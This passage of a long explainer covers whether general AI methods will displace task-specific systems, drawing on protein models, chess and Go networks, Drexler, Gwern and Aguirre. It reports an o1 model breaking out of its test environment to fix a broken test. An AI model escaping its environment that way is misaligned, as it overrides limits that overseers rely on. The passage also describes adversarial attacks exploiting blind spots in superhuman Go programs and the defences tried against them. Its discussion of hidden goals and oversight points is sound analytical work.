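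*Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, describes mixed results for built-in rotational symmetry and calls for more side-by-side comparisons. Many developers are already moving away from built-in symmetry. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) describes this trend in models that generate molecules and materials, with AlphaFold 3 as the best-known case, and attributes it to simpler code and less computation. None of these experiments shows that building in a correct symmetry becomes harmful as models grow, but their results differ on whether its advantage grows, stays constant or is too small to justify the extra work.

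### Brooks and Nielsen against the essay

In *A Better Lesson* (2019), a reply to Sutton, the roboticist Rodney Brooks pointed out that image-recognition networks succeed partly because people built in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. He thought that making a network learn this would increase the computation needed for training "by many orders of magnitude". Later results with other symmetries suggest that he overestimated the increase. AlphaFold 3 learned to handle rotation from rotated examples, which take little computation to produce, and AlphaZero needed very roughly twice as much search when it stopped using Go's symmetry.

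Brooks's broader objection has held up better. He called it "sleight of hand" to say that learning removes the need for human knowledge, because people then put the same effort into designing networks and assembling training sets. SimpleFold is a good example, since its plain network learned mostly from structures that specialised networks had predicted. The objection applies poorly to AlphaZero, because nobody had to assemble a training set for it.

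Brooks also wanted to count the total cost of a solution, including energy, and he doubted that computing would keep getting cheaper. He cited computer architects who thought the doubling time for a single chip was stretching from one year to twenty. If he was right, Sutton's long run could last decades. If the price of computing halved only every twenty years, falling prices would take about 28 years to match what KataGo saved through its knowledge of Go.

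Nielsen expected specialised chips and stacked circuits to cut the cost of computation by a further factor of a million or more over the next few decades, and he thought bigger budgets would have a similar effect. Budgets in protein research have grown from AlphaFold 2 to ESMC.

Nielsen's own counterexamples come from fields not usually counted as AI. Nobody builds an operating system by training a neural network, and better mathematics has contributed far more to factoring large numbers than faster computers have. Nielsen thinks that dismissing these examples because Sutton was writing only about AI avoids the problem by definition, since it counts as AI only the tasks that resist human understanding. Factoring fits the distinction between facts and opinions, because its algorithms rest on theorems, which more computation can't overturn.

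Sutton's recent summaries of "The Bitter Lesson" leave room for hand-built structure. He told Sequoia Capital that the lesson does not rule out "fancy algorithms", as long as they scale with computation. He also repeated the essay's point that prior knowledge and learning conflict only in practice, and said that the two "should be friends".

### Are language models an example?

Sutton is not convinced that large language models are the bitter lesson's greatest success, though many people cite them as such because they improved so much with scale. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), he told Dwarkesh Patel that language models use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", since they learn from text that people wrote. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another case of an approach that relies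 on human knowledge being overtaken in the end. In the 2026 interview he called them both a positive and a negative example, because they scaled enormously at first, but the internet is finite and the world is much larger.

*The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (Rogers, 2026) argues that language models work because of the scale of human data, not computation alone.

Patel suggested that a language model could be a good starting point for learning from experience. Sutton replied that people could always have started from human knowledge and then scaled up, but in practice this "has always turned out to be bad" because people get locked into the first approach. AlphaGo Master only partly supports his claim. It started from human games and became superhuman, but AlphaGo Zero later overtook it.

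Sutton's objection to human text applies less to protein models. A language model imitates what people wrote, including their mistakes. A protein language model learns from sequences that evolution produced, and a structure predictor learns from measurements of real molecules. People choose and collect this data, but it doesn't record their opinions. Protein models also have a ground truth, which Sutton says language models lack. Anyone can check an answer against it, though each check may take months in a laboratory.

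## Does a generic method produce a less task-specific system?

A generic method does not by itself produce a system that can do more tasks. DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game, and the chess network cannot play Go, just as Deep Blue cannot. Deep Blue is limited to chess because its engineers built the game into its code and chips, whereas AlphaZero's chess network is limited mainly because DeepMind trained it only on chess and gave it outputs that represent chess moves.

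### Where the limits lie

| System | Code | Inputs and outputs | Training data | Training target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Chess chips, 8,000 chess features, search rules for chess | Chess position in, move out | Almost none | Almost none, since people set most of the weights |
| AlphaZero (chess) | The rules of chess, otherwise generic | Board grids in, move probabilities and expected result out | 44 million games against itself | The search's move probabilities and the result of the game |
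| Stockfish 19 | Search rules for chess | Pieces, attacks and pawn pairs in, a score out | Hundreds of billions of chess positions | Leela's evaluations |
| AlphaFold 2 | Layers shaped around protein geometry | Protein sequence, alignment and templates in, atom positions out | Experimental structures and its own predictions | True atom positions, plus hidden letters in the alignment |
| AlphaFold 3 | Triangle updates, few protein-only parts | Proteins, DNA, RNA, small molecules and ions in, atom positions out | Experimental structures and earlier models' predictions | True atom positions, recovered from noise |
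| SimpleFold | Almost entirely standard transformer layers | One protein sequence in, atom positions out | About 9 million structures, mostly predicted | The direction from noise to the true structure |
| ESMC | Standard transformer | Protein sequence in, amino-acid probabilities and embeddings out | 2.8 billion protein sequences | Hidden amino acids |

The later systems mostly have less task-specific code, although Stockfish still has plenty. In the other three columns, every system remains tied to one subject. The code now does little to determine a system's range. For example, SimpleFold's layers are much plainer than AlphaFold 3's, but SimpleFold handles only single proteins, while AlphaFold 3 handles several kinds of molecule.

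Some of these limits remain however long a system trains. Every output of AlphaZero's chess network represents a way to move a chess piece. A Go program has to choose among 361 points on which to place a stone, and the chess network has no outputs for those moves.

Limits that come from data are looser. ESMC would accept the word "help", because H, E, L and P all stand for amino acids. But it would treat them as histidine, glutamate, leucine and proline, because it was trained only on proteins. According to *Task- and dataset-specific information in protein language models* (2026), the two smaller ESMC models were trained on 6.2 trillion tokens, all from protein databases and about six times as many as ESM-2 used. Training on more data of the same kind made the model better at proteins without giving it other abilities.

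The generic method made it easier to switch to a new task. IBM would have needed new chips and a new evaluation function to turn Deep Blue into a Go program. DeepMind had to give AlphaZero the rules of Go and a suitable input and output format, then train a new network, which was also task-specific.

### Where the range did widen

AlphaFold 3 covers more kinds of molecule than AlphaFold 2. Removing the protein-only parts made this possible, but the model also needed a broader input format and training examples of DNA, RNA and drugs. Its output is still a set of atom positions.

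Protein language models have a wider range of uses. They are trained only to fill in hidden amino acids, but other researchers can use their embeddings as input to a small second model trained for a different purpose. *Leveraging Natural Language Processing to Unravel the Mystery of Life* (2025) lists several uses of ESM-1b, the forerunner of ESM-2, including finding related proteins, predicting what an enzyme does, classifying membrane proteins and detecting clusters of genes that together make a chemical compound.

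ESM3, another model in the family, does several tasks without a second model. It represents a protein's sequence, structure and function, and can fill in whichever parts the user leaves out. For example, given part of a sequence and some keywords for the desired function, ESM3 will propose a complete protein. It is a many-task system by the definition in the opening section, though all its tasks concern proteins.

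All this widening is within molecular biology. General-purpose language models can also work in that field, as GPT-6 did when it designed proteins, because text written by people includes a great deal about proteins. ESMC learned from protein sequences, which contain no prose, so it cannot write an English sentence.

A model limited to a single domain can still be broad enough to worry regulators. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that ESM3 belongs in the category of the European Union's AI Act that carries the heaviest duties for general-purpose models. It examines the open version because that is the one a malicious user could most easily copy and run. Even if the legal argument fails, a model trained only on proteins could help someone design a harmful protein.

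### What developers lost with the readable terms

Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* contrasts the old evaluation, a function of chess concepts "handcrafted by experts", with a network that works from basic inputs. The old function produced separate scores for material, mobility, king safety, threats, passed pawns and other concepts, so a developer who disagreed with an evaluation could see which score was responsible. The network outputs a single number, calculated from hundreds of unnamed intermediate totals.

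Readable terms also made repairs easier. When Joel Benjamin noticed that Deep Blue opened files for its rooks too early, an engineer could write a rule about rooks. Developers of a neural network usually have to change the training data or inputs, retrain, and test whether the fault is gone.

Finally, the older, hand-built evaluation functions were a complete list of what the program could take into account. Anyone could read Deep Blue's features and confirm that they were all about chess. The machine's play was still hard to predict, because thousands of weights interacted and the search went through millions of positions a second.

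Stockfish's old terms have since found another use. Researchers use them as a vocabulary for describing what chess networks have learned.

### Human chess concepts inside AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested whether a network trained without human games had learned human concepts. They retrained AlphaZero on chess and saved copies of the network during training. They ran positions from 100,000 human games through these copies and recorded the 16,384 numbers output by each of the network's 20 main blocks.

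For each concept, they trained a probe to predict the concept's value from those numbers. The probe could only add up weighted numbers, and a penalty made it use few of them, so it had little capacity to work out chess concepts on its own. The concepts included the terms of Stockfish 8's evaluation function and 116 others, such as whether a player has a pinned piece. For concepts with a range of values, the measure of success was

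r² = 1 − Σ (c − ĉ)² / Σ (c − c̄)²

where c is the concept's true value in a position, ĉ is the probe's prediction, c̄ is the average value, and the sums run over the test positions. Suppose Stockfish scores three positions at 1, 3 and 5, and the probe predicts 2, 3 and 4. The squared errors add up to 2 and the squared distances from the average add up to 8, so r² is 0.75. A perfect probe would score 1, and one that always gave the average would score 0.

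For Stockfish 8's total score, r² was very low early in training but passed 0.75 at the tenth block after 64,000 training steps. Many other concepts began to appear around 32,000 steps, when AlphaZero's choice of openings was also changing quickly. AlphaZero's estimate of who was winning depended mostly on material early in training, and king safety and mobility became important only later.

The probe's largest errors included 12 positions where it favoured White far more than Stockfish's evaluation did. In all 12, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation did not need to account for such captures because its search would find them, whereas AlphaZero's network apparently accounted for them itself.

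These results are correlations. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that a probe may detect something that tends to accompany a concept rather than the concept itself, and that it can't show whether the network uses the information. Some concepts, particularly ones about pawns, were hard to recover.

A probe also detects only the concepts people train it to detect. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports that AlphaZero's games have features that human games lack. The researchers developed a way to extract new concepts from the network and had four leading grandmasters study positions that illustrated them. A list of human concepts therefore describes only part of what AlphaZero learned.

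### Looking ahead without a search

AlphaZero and Leela look ahead with a tree search that people wrote. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether Leela's network looks ahead by itself. They switched off the tree search and studied the network alone, a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters that chooses a move after processing the position once.

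The test used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In one example, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, it should hold important information about h4 before it makes the first move.

To test this, the researchers ran the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered position with a different best move. They then copied the network's activations for one square from the altered run into the original run, and measured how much less likely the correct move became. This technique, activation patching, shows whether the network depends on the information at that square. At layer 10, patching the square of the player's second move (h4 in the example) would typically cut a 50 per cent probability for the correct move to 13 per cent. Patching the most influential unrelated square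 would cut it only to about 37 per cent.

They also found an attention head that passes information from the later move's square back to the first move's. It has 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. Zeroing the one weight that links these two squares did much more damage than zeroing all the other 4,095. A probe could predict the later move with 92 per cent accuracy, against 15 per cent for a probe on a network with random weights.

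Together these tests are stronger evidence than a probe alone, because changing the network's internal state changed its choice of move. But they cover only difficult puzzles that the network solved, and they follow a single line of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended them to puzzles with two good lines. Disrupting the squares of one line often made the network choose the other, so it seems to consider alternatives. Cruz also found faint traces of the seventh move, counting both players' moves. How far the network looked ahead depended heavily on the type of position.

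Leela's network developed this look-ahead without anyone programming it in, because it learned to match moves that a tree search had chosen, and anticipating replies helps with that. Planning has also developed in a network that had no tree search to imitate. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes into place. The agent formed internal plans, and altering those plans changed its actions.

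### Finding the right move and playing another

Finding look-ahead in Leela does not show that look-ahead decides its moves. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied the same network with the logit lens, which shows the move the network would choose if it stopped at a given layer.

In many puzzles, a middle layer ranked the correct move first, but the final layer ranked a different move first. The researchers collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", about 46 per cent of which ended in checkmate. The look-ahead still worked in them, since a probe could predict the later move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles.

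The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68 per cent the network played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to learned preferences for safe play, which are sensible in most games but wrong in the rare position that calls for a sacrifice.

To test the explanation, they adjusted the network's internal numbers at layer 13 so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. In a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent. Random adjustments helped much less. However, the change also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, and it made the network fail 129 that it had previously solved. It may therefore have made the network play more aggressively in general, which is an advantage in puzzles because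 many reward sacrifices. The experiment supports the idea that caution contributes to the errors, but it does not show exactly how the final layers override the earlier ones.

When the researchers ran Leela's search on the forgotten puzzles, the correct move received an average of 93 per cent of the visits, so the training target for these positions would have favoured the correct move. The full engine also finds these moves if it has enough time to search. But a researcher who had found only the look-ahead mechanism would have wrongly predicted the network's move in thousands of positions.

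### Blind spots in superhuman Go programs

A program that plays ordinary games well can still have serious weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes programs trained only to beat KataGo. The best known of these adversarial programs won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateurs can easily beat the adversarial program. It gets KataGo to lose a large ring-shaped group of stones. It still won 72 per cent of its games when KataGo ran 10 million simulations per move. The same strategy also beat other superhuman programs, and human experts have learned to use it.

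An earlier version of the attack tricked KataGo into passing too soon. The researchers stopped this with a hand-written rule about when KataGo may pass, but the attack using ring-shaped groups was much harder to defend against.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences and also trained new attackers against each defended program. The last column gives results when the defender runs 65,536 simulations per move.

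| Defence | Against known attacks | Games lost to a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Training on example positions from the attack | Never lost to the original attacker | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against new attackers | Lost a few per cent of games | 42% |
| A transformer instead of a convolutional network | Lost 2.5% to the original attacker, with less search | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. One new attacker beat the program from the nine-round defence in 81 per cent of games when the program ran 512 simulations per move, but in only 4 per cent when the program ran 4,096. But every defended program remained vulnerable to some variation on the ring-shaped group, which a human beginner can learn to handle.

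The transformer result is the most relevant to the debate about built-in structure. KataGo's developer had suggested that the weakness might come from convolution, which works on small neighbourhoods, but the transformer failed in the same way. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never reach the positions that would expose its mistake. If they are right, the generic training method caused the weakness, and the millions of games it generated did not correct it.

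These failures concern how well a program does its task. A Go program that misjudges a group may lose the game, but it still only plays Go.

### Could a learned system have goals outside its task?

The chess and Sokoban studies show that a network can learn to plan without anyone programming it to. The plans found in these studies all concern the task itself, either chess moves or box pushes. None of the studies found a goal outside the game, but they didn't look for one, and methods like these can't prove that a network with 109 million parameters lacks one.

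The better argument rests on the system's inputs, outputs and training objective, which people can still read. Leela's network receives a chess position and returns move probabilities and a forecast of the result. It has no information about the computer it runs on or the people using it, and its training rewarded only predictions about chess, so a goal outside chess would have had no way to develop. Such a goal also could not have taken effect, because the network has no output through which to pursue it.

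This argument shows what the network can receive and produce, but not what it computes in between. Researchers have to infer that from tests of its behaviour and partial interpretations of its internals, whereas reading the code was once enough. Behavioural tests can miss a lot, as the Go results show, and even an accurate interpretation can lead to a wrong prediction, as it did with the forgotten puzzles. Jenner and colleagues suggest using networks like Leela to study the risks of learned planning on a small scale, since it is easy to check which move was right in chess.

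The argument from a system's inputs and outputs is weaker when their range is wider. The worst a chess network can do is recommend a bad move, but ESM3 can propose proteins that a laboratory could make. Knowing that ESM3 works only on proteins is little help in judging whether a particular design would be harmful, which requires testing the design itself.

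## Will developers go on building task-specific systems?

Developers were still building task-specific systems in 2026, and the bitter lesson does not imply that they will stop. Biohub released ESMFold2 that year, and Isomorphic Labs announced IsoDDE. But by then Google DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team and moved many scientists to Gemini, its general-purpose language model. General AI agents have also begun to use specialised models as tools, so developers can combine the two kinds of system.

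The debate often mixes the question of whether a system does one task or many with the question of whether it is a tool or an agent. A tool gives people information to act on, while an agent takes actions itself. A program that bids in auctions is a task-specific agent, and a chatbot that only answers questions is a general tool.

### Drexler's case for many services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that a collection of limited AI services could do everything a single general agent could. Many researchers expected AI development to end in one self-improving agent, and he thought there was little practical reason to build it. His argument has five steps:

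1. People value an AI system for what it does, such as driving a car or proving a theorem.
2. No single service needs every ability.
3. People will keep wanting new services, so someone has to develop them. AI can do more and more of this work, which makes development a service too.
4. A collection of services that can produce new services is as general as a single agent.
5. A single agent therefore adds little, and it is harder to test because all its abilities sit inside one opaque system.

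He also expected stronger optimisation to make each service more focused, and wrote that well-optimised components would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". If developers reward a system for doing a limited task quickly and cheaply, any computation it spends on something else is wasted.

Drexler did not think this would make AI safe. The same services could help someone build a dangerous agent, and he thought somebody probably would unless others actively prevented it. He also warned that several services working together might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it.

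The best reply to Drexler concerns cost. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a 2023 post about his "comprehensive AI services", points out that he left out foundation models, large models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks. In its hypothetical example, a separate system for each task costs $1 trillion, while a foundation model costs $999 billion and each adaptation costs another $1 billion.

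| Number of tasks | Separate systems | Foundation model plus adaptations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion |
| 100 | $100 trillion | $1.099 trillion |

Given these numbers, no developer who wanted systems for more than one task would build each from scratch. But the finished products could still be specialised. According to the post, developers are likely to shrink an adapted model as far as its task allows, because small models are cheaper to run. The model behind a translation service could shrink a great deal, while one that did the work of a chief executive might need all its general knowledge.

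Drexler accepted much of this in his own 2023 review of *Reframing Superintelligence*. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but one general technology, the language model, turned out to be able to provide many of them. This "significantly (but not decisively)" weakened his claim that a single general system would be too complex. He also thought general agents looked easier to build than he had expected. However, he noted that companies still adapt general models to particular jobs through extra training and written instructions, so a general model can make specialisation easier.

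Readers of the 2023 post disagreed about who had been right. One argued that a few laboratories had produced a few large models, with every copy sharing the same memories and much the same values, and that this looked more like one agent than a market of services. The post's author replied that GPT-4 was a limited service that did not pursue long-term goals or coordinate with its copies. The reader also predicted that companies would move towards agents. That prediction has held up better than the description of GPT-4 as a service, since Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now compete to build agents.

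### Gwern on why agents win

The writer Gwern Branwen makes the opposite case in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. His first argument is economic. People want results more than advice: they would rather arrive at their destination than receive good directions. An agent also saves the time that a person would spend approving each step. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the size of this saving:

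speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

Here h is the person's initial share of the time, and k is how many times faster the AI becomes. If the person takes half the time, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the overall speed. If the person takes a tenth of the time and the AI becomes ten times faster, the whole process becomes 5.3 times faster, and the person then accounts for more than half of the remaining time. A company therefore gains more from removing the person as the AI gets faster.

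Gwern's chess example is a form of the game in which people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, most moves came from the programs, and people picked among their suggestions. By around 2007, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

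Gwern's second argument is that agents will also be more intelligent. A system that can choose its own training examples, decide how long to work on a problem or run experiments can learn more than one that only receives a fixed data set. AlphaGo became superhuman after it moved from predicting human moves to playing games itself. Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to only answer questions.

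The proof has conditions, some of which Gwern states. The agent needs enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful, and enough time to make up for what it loses by exploring. He also admits that agents are harder to build and can take much more computation to train. The proof therefore covers the best possible agent and the best possible tool, but a developer has to compare the ones they can build on a given budget. Language models can gain a great deal of ability from training on a fixed collection of text before anyone adds actions, so a developer may get most of the intelligence without the agency. But Gwern notes that GPT-3 learned to imitate agents just by predicting text, so such a model may not remain just a tool.

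Even if Gwern is right about agents, his argument does not favour general systems over task-specific ones. He uses "action" broadly, to include a network selecting which parts of its input to process. By that standard AlphaZero is highly agentic, because it chooses which positions to search and generates its own training games, but each of its networks plays only one game.

The economic argument is also weaker when the slow step is physical. Suppose that designing a protein takes a day of computation, a scientist takes a day to approve the design, and laboratory tests take 98 days. Removing the scientist would save one day in a hundred. In high-frequency trading, Gwern's main example, removing the human could double the speed.

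### Aguirre's case for rules

The physicist Anthony Aguirre agrees that competition favours general agents, and in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) he asks governments to change the incentives. He thinks AI is most dangerous when it combines high autonomy, great generality and very high capability. A system without one of these is easier to manage, and he gives the example of AlphaGo, which is highly capable but narrow and controllable. He wants developers to build such "Tool AI", which he believes would provide almost everything people want from AI.

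Companies and countries will not hold back alone, he argues, because each fears that its rivals will continue. Governments therefore need a limit that they can check, and computation is easier to measure than intelligence. It also depends on specialised chips from a handful of companies. His main proposals are:

- Developers would have to report the computation behind any model above 10^25 operations in total or 10^18 operations a second.
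- Governments would initially ban anything above 10^27 operations in total or 10^20 a second.
- Developers of systems that combine all three properties would be liable for any harm, whether or not they were at fault. Those who could show that their system was narrow, weak or passive would face ordinary liability.
- Regulators would license the more capable systems and demand stronger evidence of safety as capability rose.

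These limits would barely affect protein models. Training ESMC, the language model inside ESMFold2, took about 1/40 of the computation set as the reporting threshold and less than 1/4,000 of the cap. The difference in liability would give companies a direct financial reason to keep their systems narrow.

The proposal's greatest weakness is that rivals must agree to a limit that each would gain by breaking, and the limit must then keep working. Aguirre accepts that at least the United States and China would have to decide against building superintelligence. He also cites a study that found the computation needed for the same image-recognition performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If that rate held for general models, in about five years 10^25 operations would achieve what 10^27 achieve today, so governments would have to keep lowering the limit. Eventually, a limit low enough to stop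 dangerous general systems might also block large specialised ones.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, raises a different objection. It argues that engineers cannot make an AI behave like a tool just by wanting it to, because training a system to be more effective also tends to make it more driven. One of its examples is o1, an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. The objection is serious for a general "tool", such as a powerful model that is only supposed to answer questions, but weaker for a structure predictor, which can only return atom positions.

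Aguirre does not think narrowness is sufficient either. He would put an expert virology system in a stricter licensing tier even if it were narrow and passive, which fits the concern about protein models such as ESM3. He also warns that greatly increasing any one of the three properties tends to increase the others.

### The step missing from the bitter lesson

Some people infer from the bitter lesson that task-specific systems will disappear. The inference usually goes like this:

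1. General methods that use more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge.
2. Computation will keep getting cheaper.
3. General methods will therefore produce the best systems.
4. A general method can train one system on many tasks.
5. That system will therefore beat every task-specific system.

The fifth step does not follow from the others. It needs the further premise that, at equal cost, training on many tasks gives better results on each task than training on that task alone. Sutton's essay does not supply this premise, and AlphaZero's success did not depend on it.

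Whether the premise is true depends partly on what "equal cost" means. Suppose a developer has a budget of C operations and spends a share s of it on the task of interest. Each operation spent on other tasks is worth t operations on this one, because some of what the model learns carries over. The useful computation for the task is then

C × (s + t × (1 − s))

Let C be 1,000 units, spread evenly over ten tasks, so s is 0.1. If t is 0.2, the general model gets 1,000 × (0.1 + 0.18) = 280 useful units for each task.

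| Choice | Total cost | Useful computation for each task |
|---|---|---|
| One general model for ten tasks | 1,000 | 280 |
| Ten specialised models | 1,000 | 100 |
| One specialised model for one task | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A company that wants all ten tasks done should build the general model, but a laboratory that wants only one done should spend its whole budget on that task. This is because the general model could match the specialist only if t were at least 1, meaning that practice on other tasks was at least as useful as practice on the task itself.

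Training a system on other tasks can help when its main task runs out of data. A network that has gone through all the known protein structures many times may learn almost nothing from another pass but still benefit from training on a related task. This reason for adding other tasks is weaker in Go and chess, because self-play can always supply more examples.

Adapting somebody else's general model may cost a developer far less than building a specialist system, because the original training is already paid for. The developer could then choose the general model, provided it is good enough at the task, even if a specialist would have been better for the same total computation.

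AlphaFold 3 gives mixed evidence on whether training one system on several tasks helps. It beat its predecessor on proteins while covering more kinds of molecule, but its architecture was also different, so the improvement may not have come from the broader training. Its developers also had to compromise between abilities that peaked at different points in training.

### DeepMind breaks up the AlphaFold team

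In late July 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*, DeepMind had reassigned most of the original authors over the previous year, and nearly a quarter of its full-time authors had left the company. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold 2, had moved to a team improving Google's coding models before announcing that he was leaving for Anthropic. Two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, were to join him.

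Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science research, described a change of strategy. For nine years DeepMind had organised its scientific work around "grand challenges", each with a concrete goal. It now also builds Gemini-based systems to help scientists and eventually automate parts of research.

This is good evidence that DeepMind expects more from general models than it once did. Leading AlphaFold researchers have also moved to work on coding models, which suggests the same, since they could probably have stayed in protein research.

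The breakup of the AlphaFold team is weaker evidence that specialised protein models have stopped being worthwhile. DeepMind told Randolph, for *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, that many of the moves had happened more than a year before the news, so the breakup was not a sudden decision in the summer of 2026. Some researchers went to Isomorphic Labs, where protein structure is central, and others to enzyme design, nuclear fusion and genomics. Engadget's headline described the project as shut down, but the public database and prediction server are still available.

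The team may also have broken up because it had succeeded. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, told Randolph that the decision was "not surprising". In his view, DeepMind chose protein structure because success would be easy to judge, and the company had succeeded. Moult said in 2020 that AlphaFold had "largely solved" the structure-prediction problem, but he lists many related problems that remain open. Researchers still struggle to predict how proteins change shape as they work and how other molecules bind to them. Groups outside DeepMind had already reproduced and extended much of AlphaFold, so the field no longer depended on the original team.

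DeepMind's leadership changes in August were also mixed evidence. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and the development of Gemini. Hassabis told staff he believed artificial general intelligence was close, but also that he would spend more time at Isomorphic Labs.

### Two mathematics olympiads

Mathematics offers a clearer case of a general model overtaking specialised ones. In 2024 DeepMind used two specialised systems on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AlphaProof combined a language model with AlphaZero's learning algorithm to search for proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets software check every step. AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model with a hand-built engine for geometrical deduction. In 2025 DeepMind used a version of Gemini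 Deep Think, a general language model that uses extra computation to reason.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| System | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Gemini Deep Think |
| Input | Problems that people had translated into formal language | The problems in ordinary language |
| Time | Minutes for one problem, up to three days for others | Within the contest's limit of 4.5 hours a session |
| Problems solved | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
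| Score | 28 of 42, silver-medal standard | 35 of 42, gold-medal standard |

Within a year, the general model had scored higher in less time and without human translators. The problems were different, so the scores are not directly comparable, but the improvements in speed and in working without translators do not depend on how hard the problems were.

The comparison still does not establish the missing premise. DeepMind did not hold computation constant, and the 2025 system, Deep Think, benefited from another year of research. Deep Think was also not a purely general model, because DeepMind had given this version extra training on mathematical reasoning and some general advice about olympiad problems. The specialised systems already depended on general ones, because DeepMind used Gemini to turn about a million problems into formal statements for AlphaProof's training.

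Mathematics also suits language models unusually well. People write proofs in words and symbols, and many worked solutions are available as text, but nobody writes a description of a protein's fold that gives the position of every atom. AlphaProof still has one advantage, since software can check its proofs, while human graders had to read Deep Think's.

### A general model without a structure predictor

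OpenAI's work with GPT-6 comes closest to a direct test of a general model on protein structure. The models designed proteins well but fell far short of ESMFold2 at predicting complete structures, which suggests that general ability does not yet replace specialised training for structure prediction. OpenAI developed the models itself, so it had little reason to exaggerate the failure. A general model might still learn the task if a company added protein structures to its training data or gave it an output designed for coordinates, but the result would then contain something much like a specialised predictor.

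Companies and institutes evidently still see a use for specialised models. ESMFold2 and IsoDDE are two examples. Another is DeepMind's AlphaGenome, introduced in 2025, which reads up to a million letters of DNA and predicts how changes to them affect gene activity. Biohub perhaps provides the strongest evidence, because it trained a large language model for proteins after general language models had already become powerful.

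Speed is another reason to keep specialised models. A general model that reasoned through every protein in words would probably be far too slow to fill an atlas like Biohub's, even if it became accurate.

### When a general agent uses the predictor

A general model can run a structure-prediction program instead of predicting structures itself. In the Virtual Lab, a project led by Stanford researchers and published in 2025, agents based on a language model designed nanobodies against new variants of the COVID-19 virus. The agents chose an ESM protein language model, AlphaFold-Multimer and the modelling program Rosetta, and wrote code to combine them. A human researcher gave them occasional guidance.

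Drexler expected broadly capable systems to coordinate narrower ones, much as a company divides work among specialists. In his 2023 review, he thought language models were already moving in that direction, as developers connected them to other software. If he is right, better general models could increase the demand for specialised ones.

The arrangement changes what narrowness can contribute to safety. An agent asked to design a protein might work like this:

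1. It decides what the protein should do and proposes several sequences.
2. It sends each sequence to a structure predictor.
3. The predictor returns atom positions and a confidence score.
4. The agent uses these to revise the sequences, and repeats the process.
5. It recommends designs to a laboratory, or orders them itself if it has permission.

The predictor is used only in the third step, where it does exactly what it would do for a human user, so the argument from its inputs, outputs and training still holds. But that argument does not cover the agent, which chooses the goal's details and the sequences, and decides what happens to the results.

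The narrow model also makes the agent more capable. A general model that gets most folds wrong on its own can obtain accurate structures from ESMFold2 in seconds. *LLMs as a planning overhang* similarly argues that language models used as planning tools may be largely harmless themselves but act as "an accelerant" once agents arrive. It discusses slowing down work on such tools for that reason. Slowing down work on protein predictors would be difficult, since anyone can already download several of the best ones.

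Aguirre also favours combining components, but he wants people to be able to monitor how they work together. No component in his design would come close to general intelligence. If a highly capable general agent coordinates the components, the combined system has all three properties he considers dangerous, however narrow its other parts are. Under his liability rules, the predictor's developer could still claim the exemption for narrow systems, but the agent's developer could not.

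Keeping the predictor separate gives people places to intervene. They can decide which programs the agent may run, record each request and require a person's approval before a laboratory makes anything. Drexler saw such boundaries between components as a major advantage over a single system. Approval at the laboratory stage would also add little delay, because the experiments are already slow. The records alone would be less useful, because a request to predict a harmful protein is a string of amino-acid letters like any other request, and someone would still have to work out what the protein does.
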